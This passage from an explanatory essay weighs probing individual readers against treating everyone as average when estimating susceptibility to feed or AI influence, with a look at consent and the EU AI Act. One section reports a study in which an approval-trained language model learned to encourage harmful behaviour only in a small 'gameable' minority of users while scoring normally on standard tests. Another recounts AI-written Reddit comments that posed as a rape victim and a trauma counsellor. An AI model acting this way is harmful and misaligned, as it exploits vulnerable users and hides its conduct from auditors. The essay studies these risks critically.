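Efron and Morris had proposed a remedy for this weakness in 1971. They observed that the usual pooled estimate has a high expected error for anyone far from the prior mean, and suggested compromises between that estimate and one based only on the person's own data. One such rule pools as usual but never moves the estimate more than a fixed amount from the one based on the person's own data.

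With a limit of one standard error, Martin's estimate can't fall by more than 0.15, so it becomes 0.35 instead of 0.14. For ordinary readers, the limited rule keeps about 87% of the improvement that full pooling gives. However unusual a person is, their expected squared error is at most twice what it would be using only their own data. A tighter limit would protect unusual people better and help ordinary people less.

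The main advantage of such a limit over the two-group prior is that the operator can use it without knowing how many people are susceptible. The disadvantage is that 0.35 is an unlikely value for Martin, whichever group he belongs to. The limit prevents a very bad estimate, but the operator doesn't learn from it which kind of reader he is.

### Do people differ enough for this to matter?

All these priors are invented. In the snack experiment described earlier, the estimated change per choice had a standard deviation of about half its mean, the same proportion as in the one-group prior. But that experiment had 30 participants. If 2% of people were highly susceptible, a sample of that size would have a 55% chance of including none of them.

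Research on tailored persuasion gives some reason to think that people are alike. If they responded very differently to the same message, tailored messages should persuade better than generic ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews this work and reports mixed results. Messages that match a recipient's personality or values can outperform generic ones, and in one study GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. Other large studies found that tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt.

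However, a small gain from tailoring is only weak evidence that people are equally susceptible. If the same argument works best on everyone, tailoring achieves nothing, even if that argument moves Martin five times as far as Ruth. Average effects could also be similar across age groups or political parties even if 2% of each group were more susceptible than the rest. Similar averages do suggest that an operator can't identify susceptible people from demographic data. The review also cites a study in which the effects of deceptive AI arguments varied with a person's existing position, knowledge of the topic and involvement in it.

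### An AI system that found the minority

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that a small group of users was enough to change how an AI system behaved. The researchers trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rewarded the chatbot for good advice, but some, whom the paper calls "gameable", rewarded it for encouraging them.

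When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to act appropriately with the vast majority of the others. It distinguished them by their descriptions, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, so it could use other cues. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored about the same as before training.

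The experiment shows that training on approval can exploit a difference between users that doesn't show up in averages. If the model harmed all of the 2% of users who are gameable and nobody else, an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no harm. Williams and colleagues built the two kinds of user into the simulation, so the experiment is not evidence that 2% of real people are gameable.

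The experiment also suggests that such cues could inform a population prior. Suppose a user's messages raised the starting probability that they are susceptible from 2% to 20%. An estimate of 0.5 from the user's own data would then give an 84% chance that they are susceptible, instead of 31%, without further probing.

### Rare patterns in real conversations

A small share of conversations with real assistants could distort a user's beliefs or replace the user's own values and decisions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI model to look for such conversations among 1.5 million with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In the most common severe pattern, found in 0.076% of conversations, the assistant confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable,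 for example in an acute crisis.

Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for such harm, compared with under 1% of those about software. The potential was also higher when users showed signs of vulnerability, dependence or emotional attachment, which an operator might use as cues. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. This makes the incentive in the simulated therapy chatbot more plausible.

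These figures can't replace the invented 2% because they count conversations, not people. If everyone has 100 conversations a year and the severe pattern occurs at random, a rate of 0.076% of conversations means about 7% of users encounter it at least once a year. If it instead occurs in half of certain users' conversations and never in anyone else's, it affects only about 0.15% of users. The first case would give little reason to think people differ, while the second would suggest a small, distinct group.

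The classification also mostly measures the potential for harm, rather than whether anyone changed. Sharma and colleagues did find signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, for example because the user acted on a false conspiracy theory. They regard this as a lower bound, since people may act on bad advice without telling the assistant. Even these cases don't give an influence coefficient, because a user who arrives with a delusion might have kept it even if the assistant hadn't confirmed it.

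### Volunteers as a source of priors

An operator who needs a prior for b could ask for volunteers, explain the probes to them and measure their reactions carefully. The volunteers would consent to bear the disturbance on behalf of everyone else.

To learn about the tail, the operator has to measure each volunteer precisely. Suppose 10 of 500 volunteers are susceptible. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, only about three of those 10 will have estimates above 0.6, the level at which ordinary readers become rare. If the standard error is 0.05, nearly all 10 will have estimates above 0.3, along with about one ordinary reader. That precision takes nine times as much probing, measured by the sum of squared probes.

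Even if the count of 10 in 500 is perfect, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 3.7%. Across that range, Martin's chance of being susceptible, given his original data, goes from 17% to 45%.

Volunteers may also differ from other people in the quality the operator wants to measure. *Computer Enabled Neuroplasticity Treatment*, a trial of a therapy for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, notes that volunteers may have characteristics that make a treatment work better for them than for others. The opposite bias is also possible, if people who know they are easily led avoid such studies. If susceptible people were half as likely to volunteer, the estimate of their share from the panel would be 1% instead of 2%, and Martin's chance would fall from 31% to 18%.

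People who drop out add to the problem. One of the datasets Fisher and colleagues used came from a Dutch study in which 975 volunteers were to fill in a diary three times a day for 30 days. Only 535 completed the 44 entries the analysis required, and 82% of the sample was female. A prior built from such a panel describes people willing to answer the same questions for a month.

### Simulating a particular person

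A *digital twin* is a language model given information about a particular person and meant to answer as that person would. If a twin of Martin reacted to crime stories as Martin does, the operator could probe the twin instead of Martin.

The most accurate twins so far come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; latest version November 2026). An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The researchers gave the interviews and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. Two weeks later, the participants answered the questions again.

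| Prediction of a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographic data only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best prompted twin closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. Twins can also work with less information than a two-hour interview provides. Removing 80% of the transcript lowered the accuracy of twins based only on interviews from 69.4% to 67.1%. But in economic games played for real money, twins did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

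A harder test gave much weaker results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on the twins and the people. Across 164 measures, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20. Twins given all the survey data were barely more accurate than twins given only demographic data (0.748 and 0.746, on a scale where random answers scored 0.629).

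These twins also had the same kind of error as the one-group prior. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to the real person's. Peng and colleagues describe the answers as "overly 'shrunk'" towards the underlying model. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, found a similar problem when older models filled in personality questionnaires from people's social media posts. The models often gave scores near the middle for people whose real scores were very high or very low.

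Park and colleagues' twins largely avoid this. In a subset of 200 people, the twins' answers matched the real person's 73% of the time and a generic simulation's 64% of the time. Better models may explain part of the improvement, but Peng and colleagues got no better results from several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, than from GPT-4.1. The type of question probably matters too, since a person's views on religion or politics are easier to infer from an interview than her reaction to an unfamiliar experiment.

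### Static answers and changes of mind

All these accuracy figures concern what people think at one time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes the same point about earlier results from Park and colleagues, which show fidelity to a questionnaire, not to a person over time. The usual way of scoring twins also leaves out change. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency over two weeks. This treats every changed answer as noise, although some of those changes may be what a model of preference change should predict.

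Park and colleagues tested whether twins respond to experimental treatments, but only by comparing group averages. Across five experiments, the twins were good at predicting which effects would be larger, but they overestimated the size of the effects by a median factor of 4.9. An operator who trusted estimates that inflated would mistake Ruth for Martin.

Twins also make little use of information about time. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, simulated people who had answered surveys during the Covid-19 pandemic. Telling the models the date and what was happening then hardly affected how accurately they predicted a particular person's answers, even though the models usually recognised the date. One model's accuracy stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%.

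Two studies tested changes of mind directly. One, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it. Eight models read 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and judged each reply separately. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models knew nothing about the posters except what they had written, and some of the "unsuccessful" replies may have gone unread. Still, the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so combining several models would not remove their shared errors.

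*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) is closer to what an operator needs. 391 people in Britain gave their position on three topics, read comments from Reddit and gave their position again. Six models simulated each person from demographic and personality data. When the models were given the person's real starting position, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting where that person ended up. But the simulated people changed position more often than the real people did, and by smaller amounts.

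That error could hide a susceptible person completely, because the average for twins that all moved slightly could match the average for a group in which one person moved a long way and nobody else moved. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them, so they could not reliably help an operator choose the message that would influence someone least.

All six models did poorly when they had to generate the starting positions themselves. To get even a roughly unbiased forecast for Martin, an operator would first have to ask him what he thinks now, and the question might itself affect his answer.

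## Which is the greater risk, disturbing the person or treating them as average?

When old records and other people's data don't show whether a reader is more like Ruth or Martin, the operator has to risk one of two errors. Probing disturbs every reader slightly, but it ends after a set number of days. Treating everyone as average suits most readers, but it pushes susceptible ones much harder than the operator intended, every day they use the feed.

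### A toy comparison

Suppose the influence coefficient b is 0.1 for 98% of readers and 0.5 for the other 2%, who are more susceptible, and σ is 0.2. The feed normally shows everyone one extra crime story a day, an amount the operator chose because it moves an ordinary reader's interest by 0.1. It moves a susceptible reader's interest by 0.5. If the operator knew which readers were susceptible, it would show them only 0.2 extra stories a day, which would move their interest by 0.1 too.

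To find them, the operator runs sixteen probes on each new reader before normal service begins. Each probe adds or removes half a story. The detection formula for small probes gives a standard error for b of 0.2/√(16 × 0.5²) = 0.1. The operator flags every reader whose estimate of b is above 0.3, which is two standard errors from both groups, and so misclassifies about 2.3% of each group.

Among 10,000 readers, 200 are susceptible, and the operator flags 195 of them. It also flags 223 of the 9,800 ordinary readers, or 2.3%. Slightly more than half of the flagged readers are therefore ordinary, and they will now get only a fifth of the extra crime stories they would otherwise have had.

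The sixteen probes move an ordinary reader by 0.05 each, or 0.8 in total if we ignore the direction, and a susceptible reader by 4. The average is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 4 = 0.86 per person. In return, each susceptible reader the operator finds moves 0.4 less every day. Averaged over all readers, that saves 0.02 × 0.977 × 0.4 = 0.0078 a day. If every shift counts as harm, probing therefore pays off after 0.86/0.0078, or about 110 days. (It would take about 90 if the smaller shifts of wrongly flagged readers also counted as a gain.)

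Now suppose that only movement beyond 0.1 in a day counts as harm. The probes then do no harm to ordinary readers. Each probe moves a susceptible reader by 0.25, which is 0.15 over the limit, so the total harm from sixteen probes is 2.4 for that reader and 0.048 for the average reader. The daily saving is still 0.0078, so the benefit of probing exceeds the harm after about 6 days.

The longer estimate also depends on how many readers are susceptible. If the share were 0.5% instead of 2%, the 110 days would become about 420, because the operator would disturb nearly as many people to protect far fewer. The 6 days would not change, because under that way of counting only susceptible readers are harmed or helped. Doubling the noise, σ, to 0.4 would require 64 probes and lengthen the two periods to about 440 and 25 days.

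If every shift in people's preferences matters, a service that they use for only a week should therefore not probe them. The same applies to a service whose readers change so much that the operator would have to repeat the probes every three months, because each round would end before its benefits outweighed the disturbance.

### Do many small shifts matter?

The choice between 110 days and 6 is a judgement about harm that more data on readers would not settle. There are good reasons to ignore the smaller shifts. An ordinary reader's interest changes by about 0.2 on a typical day for reasons unrelated to the feed, four times as much as a probe moves it. The probes can also alternate in direction, so that their effects mostly or entirely cancel. An ordinary reader's interest also shifts as far in eight days of normal service as in all sixteen probes.

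If every shift counts, and a total movement of 0.8 is a serious objection to probing, then normal service is much worse, because it moves the same reader by 36.5 in a year. The table compares three policies over a year, the third of which gives every reader only 0.2 extra stories a day.

| Policy | Average total movement | Average movement beyond 0.1 a day | Extra stories for an ordinary reader |
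|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as average | 39.4 | 2.9 | 365 |
| Probe, then limit those flagged | 36.8 | 0.1 | 358 |
| Limit everyone | 7.9 | 0 | 73 |

Probing hardly reduces the total shift, so someone who counts every shift should want to limit everyone instead. But probing removes nearly all the excess, and ordinary readers lose very few stories, so there is good reason to probe if only large shifts count.

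The same disagreement arose over a real experiment on Facebook. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Adam Kramer of Facebook and two colleagues from Cornell University, describes how the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. For control groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

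The effects were tiny. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. All the effects were between 0.001 and 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues argued that such effects still matter because of Facebook's size. They calculated that even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they also mentioned the link between emotions and physical health. But if small shifts are important enough to study, they are also important enough to need permission. The researchers could have defended the experiment as harmless by calling an effect of one word in a thousand trivial, but that would also have made the finding less important.

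They add up small effects across many people, whereas in the toy comparison the effects also add up over time in one person. The two sums can justify different policies. A shift of 0.05 that fades within a week may harm no reader but still affect an election if millions of readers shift the same way that week. Alternating the probes, with half the readers starting on "more" and half on "less", would avoid most of that collective effect.

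### Who bears each error, and who would notice

Most of the people that probing disturbs can't benefit from it, and averages hide this. In the toy example, ordinary readers, who gain nothing, bear 91% of the total disturbance. Each of them moves by 0.8 and has a 2.3% chance of losing stories by mistake. A susceptible reader moves by 4 during the probes, but then moves 0.4 less each day if the operator flags him correctly, so he comes out ahead after about ten days even if every shift counts. Martin would therefore have reason to volunteer if he knew he was susceptible.

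The operator could reduce false alarms, and so spare ordinary readers needless limits, by probing flagged readers a second time. Another sixteen probes would clear all but about five of the 223 ordinary readers and wrongly clear only four or five of the 195 susceptible ones. The second round would add less than 0.1 to the average disturbance per reader, but about four fifths of the added disturbance would fall on susceptible readers, the people the test is meant to protect.

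The effects of the two errors also differ in how long they last. The effect of a short series of probes would probably fade over several months, as most of the effect of a single AI conversation did. The feed keeps influencing Martin for as long as he uses it, so the effect of daily exposure has no time to fade.

The operator is also much more likely to notice the disturbance caused by probing than the mistake of treating Martin as average. The probes are deliberate, so there is a record of who received them and when, and the results include an estimate of how much each person's preferences shifted. Nobody keeps such a record of the mistake. Martin clicks on more crime stories, which the operator may count as a success, and he sees a feed that suits him because his interest has grown to match it.

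### The case for probing and the case against

The argument for probing is that the standard policy moves Martin by 0.5 a day, so declining to probe doesn't leave him alone. The probes have a fixed end and the operator can stop them early if Martin reacts strongly, whereas the mistake of treating him as average continues until someone looks for it.

The most serious objection is that probing produces a list of people who are easy to influence. Paul and colleagues estimate susceptibility to steer people with less effort, and Williams and colleagues trained a simulated therapy chatbot that learned to exploit the users who would reward it for bad advice. Even an operator with good intentions might sell the company, suffer a data leak or come under pressure to raise revenue. The toy calculation leaves out this harm, which could easily exceed the harm from the probes, because one use of the list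 to persuade susceptible people could undo years of protection. An operator can reduce the risk by storing only each reader's exposure limit and deleting the estimate, but a low limit still suggests that a reader is susceptible.

The calculation also assumes things that an operator would not know: two clearly separate groups, one stable b per person, a known σ and a direct view of x. Susceptibility to crime news may be a poor predictor of susceptibility to diet advice, and each topic would then need its own probes. If real people vary only slightly around the average, the probes would disturb everyone without identifying anyone who needs protection. There is too little evidence on how widely people differ to rule this out.

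How much these objections matter depends on the system. A single large push is more dangerous where people can act on it irreversibly, for example by handing over savings or leaving a partner. Sixteen probes could do real damage to a susceptible person there, but so could a standard policy designed for the average user. An operator would then want a policy that is safe for susceptible people before anyone knows who they are.

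### Being careful with everyone

The operator can limit every reader to the exposure that is safe for a susceptible reader. In the toy example, everyone gets at most 0.2 extra stories a day. Nobody's preference moves by more than 0.1 a day, there is no list of susceptible people, and the operator doesn't have to probe.

For every unit of excess movement that the limit prevents, ordinary readers lose a total of 98 stories. With probing, they lose about 2.3, and all of these losses fall on readers whom the operator flagged by mistake. Losing 98 stories may be acceptable if stories are a minor pleasure and the excess movement is a step towards an obsession. It is harder to defend if the recommendations are useful, as when a patient wants a clear opinion on which of two treatments to choose.

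Some people also want to change. Someone who has moved to a new country may want a feed that gets her interested in its politics. The inactive adults who used the Just Walk app wanted it to make them walk more. A system that keeps everyone close to their present preferences fails these people, however safe it is.

One compromise is to set a low limit by default and let people ask for a higher one, but susceptible people may be more likely to ask. Suppose that a tenth of ordinary readers choose the higher limit and half of susceptible readers do, perhaps because the crime news they saw early on affected them more. Susceptible people would then make up 9% of those on the higher limit, compared with 2% of all readers. The default would protect only half of the susceptible readers, and the other half would have the least protection.

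Setting one limit for everyone also requires guessing how susceptible the most susceptible reader is. If that reader has b = 0.5, the limit is 0.2 stories, but if someone might have b = 2, it falls to 0.05. An operator who tries to cover every conceivable reader ends up showing almost nothing. Carroll and colleagues found the same excessive caution in some of the objectives they compared.

### Learning from exposure that varies anyway

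Both the probes and the strict limit look less necessary if normal service can supply the information. Suppose the feed still averages one extra crime story a day, but gives each reader half a story on some days and one and a half on others, in an order unrelated to her interest. After eight days of each, the standard error of b is 0.1, the same as with separate probes. Readers have shifted no further in total than with one story every day, so if every shift counts, collecting the information this way adds no disturbance.

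Even if only movement beyond 0.1 counts, this schedule still disturbs readers slightly, because an ordinary reader moves by 0.15 on the busier days. Alternating between no extra stories and one extra story avoids this and gives the same precision in the same time, though each reader gives up eight stories over the sixteen days. Either schedule is still an experiment, in that the operator varies what people see partly to learn about them, but it replaces some of the feed's usual influence instead of adding to it.

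Researchers can sometimes use variation that nobody arranged. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rainfall to study the same subject as the Facebook experiment without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and also affected the posts of their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed Twitter users for a week and compared what the users saw with what they wrote. Ferrara and Yang chose observation partly because they considered large-scale manipulation of content ethically troubling.

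These studies needed large numbers of people and estimated an average effect. A study that uses changes in the weather might show that emotions spread between friends without showing whose emotions spread most easily. To learn about one reader, an operator would usually have to vary what that reader sees in their feed.

### Why people object to tests more than to untested policies

People seem to judge experiments and ordinary recommendations by different standards. Experiments cause scandals and ordinary recommendations rarely do, but this may not mean that the public favours leaving readers unprobed. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some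 read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, some that the director put them on posters in treatment rooms, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to badges or posters to compare the two.

People rated the badges 3.93 and the posters 4.35 on a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), but they rated the comparison only 2.74. Yet every patient in the comparison would get one of the two measures they had approved. The researchers found the same pattern in most of the other areas they tried, including retirement plans and genetic testing.

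Consent was one of the reasons people gave. In four of the experiments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had informed the people affected or asked for their permission. Fewer than 1% made the same complaint about a policy imposed on everyone, although the policy descriptions didn't mention consent either.

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the analysis behind this result was flawed, because someone who dislikes the posters will also dislike a test that gives half the patients posters. A fair comparison, they said, should set each person's rating of the test against their rating of the policy they like least. After correcting the analysis, they found no special dislike of experiments in seven of the scenarios.

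In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the policy they liked least. Across all five, 24% of participants called the test inappropriate while accepting both policies. But when people ranked the three options, 44% put the test last and 37% put it first.

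In Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Panagiotis Mitkidis describes a later project with Nina Mazar and Christian Elbæk that challenged the earlier conclusions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that this team's direct replication reproduced the effect, and that its other six studies changed several aspects of the scenarios at once. The safest reading is that a substantial minority object to tests of policies they would accept, and that the size of this minority depends on the case and on how researchers describe it.

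An outcry over probing is therefore poor evidence that probing is the worse error. People may object to sixteen probes but not to a feed that pushes Martin ten times as far over the following months, simply because nobody calls the feed an experiment. Meyer and colleagues warned that policymakers who expect objections may give up on testing or do it in secret.

The comparison with hospital posters has limits, though. In those scenarios, patients in the test received nothing that the director couldn't have given to everybody. Probes are added to the normal service, and they are meant to find out something about each person that the person may not want a company to know. Someone could accept the poster test and refuse the probes without contradiction. Varying the normal feed is closer to the poster test, at least until the operator starts storing estimates for each person.

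### An experiment without permission

A persuasion experiment on Reddit had both features that people object to, secrecy and the use of personal information. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/changemyview, a forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by the "deltas" that posters award to comments that have changed their view.

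Members of this forum had asked for arguments against their opinions, so they are a good example of people who welcome being changed, but they had not agreed to be changed by a machine pretending to be a person. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

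Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university said the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers eventually apologised, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

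In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains when research can go ahead without prior consent. The risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the exception. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They also need the agreement of whoever is responsible for the community, in this case the moderators. Hurst thinks the Reddit study probably wasn't low-risk, because it involved posing as a trauma therapist.

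Half-story probes would probably pass the test of daily risk for an ordinary reader, but they would pass for Martin only because his daily feed already moves him twice as far. An operator who judges acceptable risk by its normal service can justify almost any probe if that service is already harmful. The condition that no other method will do is harder to meet, because the operator could first try old records, volunteers or variation within the normal feed.

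The moderators distinguished observing from intervening. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly give researchers data, and contrasted the Zurich study with work by OpenAI that had used a downloaded copy of the forum. But researchers can't learn from a downloaded copy how a particular member would respond to a new AI-written argument.

### Whose consent counts?

Asking permission first would have avoided much of the anger over these experiments. Kramer and colleagues wrote that all Facebook users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data policy when they joined. The journal that published the study later added Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which explains that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the American rules for research on people, but that its data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of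 obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* adds another common complaint, that the experiment had no meaningful ethical review by outsiders.

But proper consent can spoil the measurement. Swissinfo quotes the psychologists Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who point out that people may become suspicious and behave differently if they know a study will show them misleading information. A warning about probes could have the same effect. If it made Martin resist, so that his b fell from 0.5 to 0.2 during the sixteen probes, the operator would have an 84% chance of missing him. Once he stopped paying attention, the normal feed would move him by 0.5 a day again.

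A general notice might distort the result less. The operator could tell readers that the number of crime stories will vary over the next month, partly to find out how the feed affects them, without saying which days will have more. Readers could then refuse, and those who agreed would have no particular story to resist. Rethinking Clinical Trials reports a similar suggestion for medicine, where doctors could say they don't know which of two treatments is better and ask patients to help find out. A general notice would be harder to use with a chatbot that tests how people respond to a false claim, and operators have less excuse for such a test.

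A probe that may alter the person's values raises a deeper problem. Consent normally comes from the person who will live with the result, but here that person may have different values from the one who agreed. If a probe makes Martin keen on crime news, he may be glad of an interest he didn't want when he consented. His later approval is weak evidence that the probe was harmless, because the probe may have produced that approval. Similarly, Bob objects to conspiracy theories until the system converts him.

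Relying on people's approval afterwards would therefore favour the probes that change them most. But letting only their earlier selves decide would count against anything that helped people grow out of their old opinions, including education. One workable rule is to ask people in advance about limits instead of outcomes. A reader could agree that probes may move her interest in crime news by up to a stated amount, and that the operator will stop and tell her if they go further. Most people can judge such an offer beforehand, because a small limit means that they will be much the same afterwards.

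Asking again before every probe can be less safe, even though it seems more respectful, because each answer comes from someone the previous probe has already influenced. A hundred small changes in one direction, each with fresh consent, could add up to a change that Martin would have refused at the start. He can prevent this by setting a limit on the total change before the probing begins, provided that he can later lower the limit but not raise it while the probing continues.

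Hurst's requirement to inform people afterwards and let them withdraw is also not enough here, because the study's effect on a person remains after their data is removed. The operator would have to offer something more, such as a period without crime stories, and even that might not undo a new habit. The first round of probes should therefore be small enough that the operator could leave its effects in place without wronging anyone.

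### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act forbids some kinds of manipulation by AI, but the shifts in the toy example fall well below its threshold. The two relevant bans are in Article 5 and have applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* quote and interpret them, but the guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. In 2026 the EU amended the Act to add two more prohibitions, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

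Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Such a system breaks the rule only if it also meets three conditions: it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, or aims to; it leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made; and it causes significant physical, psychological or financial harm, or is reasonably likely to. Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

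The manipulation does not have to be intentional. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Ordinary persuasion, however, is legal. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission describes it as presenting arguments that appeal to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works.

A feed that makes Martin want five crime stories a day would almost certainly not meet these conditions, and neither would the sixteen probes. An AI companion that made a susceptible user emotionally dependent and contributed to self-harm might meet them. The law is therefore little help in choosing between the two errors when the stakes are moderate, but either error can put the operator at legal risk when the stakes are high.

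The Act's ban doesn't cover minor influence, and short-lived, reversible effects weigh less. But Recital 29, part of the Act's official explanation, includes harms that build up over time, and under the guidelines, short-term effects can become significant if they occur often. An operator therefore can't defend a harmful policy by pointing out that each day's push was small. A regulator would still have to show that the pushes added up to significant harm, and a large change in taste alone is not enough.

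Under the guidelines, authorities should normally ask how a technique affects an "average" individual in the group it targets. This idea comes from consumer law, where the average consumer is a legal standard, someone reasonably well informed and observant, rather than a statistic. Where manipulation is highly personalised, or its effects on the average person are hard to assess, authorities may consider specific individuals instead. Martin could therefore be protected under Article 5(1)(a) even if the same system did Ruth no harm.

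Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerable people, but it probably wouldn't help him. It applies only to vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. Under the guidelines, loneliness and personal grievances don't qualify, since anyone can experience them. A high influence coefficient of unknown origin wouldn't qualify either.

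An operator can't easily excuse itself by saying it never looked for susceptible users. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm, judged objectively, and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. In one example, a wellbeing chatbot encourages excessive exercise, and it is enough that the company could have expected certain users to follow the advice and be harmed. An operator with good reason to expect a few people like Martin must therefore protect them, either by identifying them or by applying limits to everyone. An operator that has already flagged him and changes nothing has even less excuse.

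The Act gives research some freedom, but mostly before release. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques on systems that are not yet on the market, and the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. The exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which separate rules allow with safeguards that include free and informed consent. Developers who probe the readers of a feed already in service therefore can't claim that exemption by calling the probing development work.

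Estimating how easily a named reader can be influenced also means building a profile of that reader. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so the operator needs a legal basis for processing the reader's personal data even if the Act permits the feed and the purpose is research. The guidelines treat messages tailored to someone's personal data or weaknesses as an example of manipulation when they lead to significant harm. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission thinks that complying with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, should reduce the risk of manipulation. The legality of estimating Martin's susceptibility would thus depend partly on how the operator used the estimate, which could help it show him fewer crime stories or sell him something harmful.
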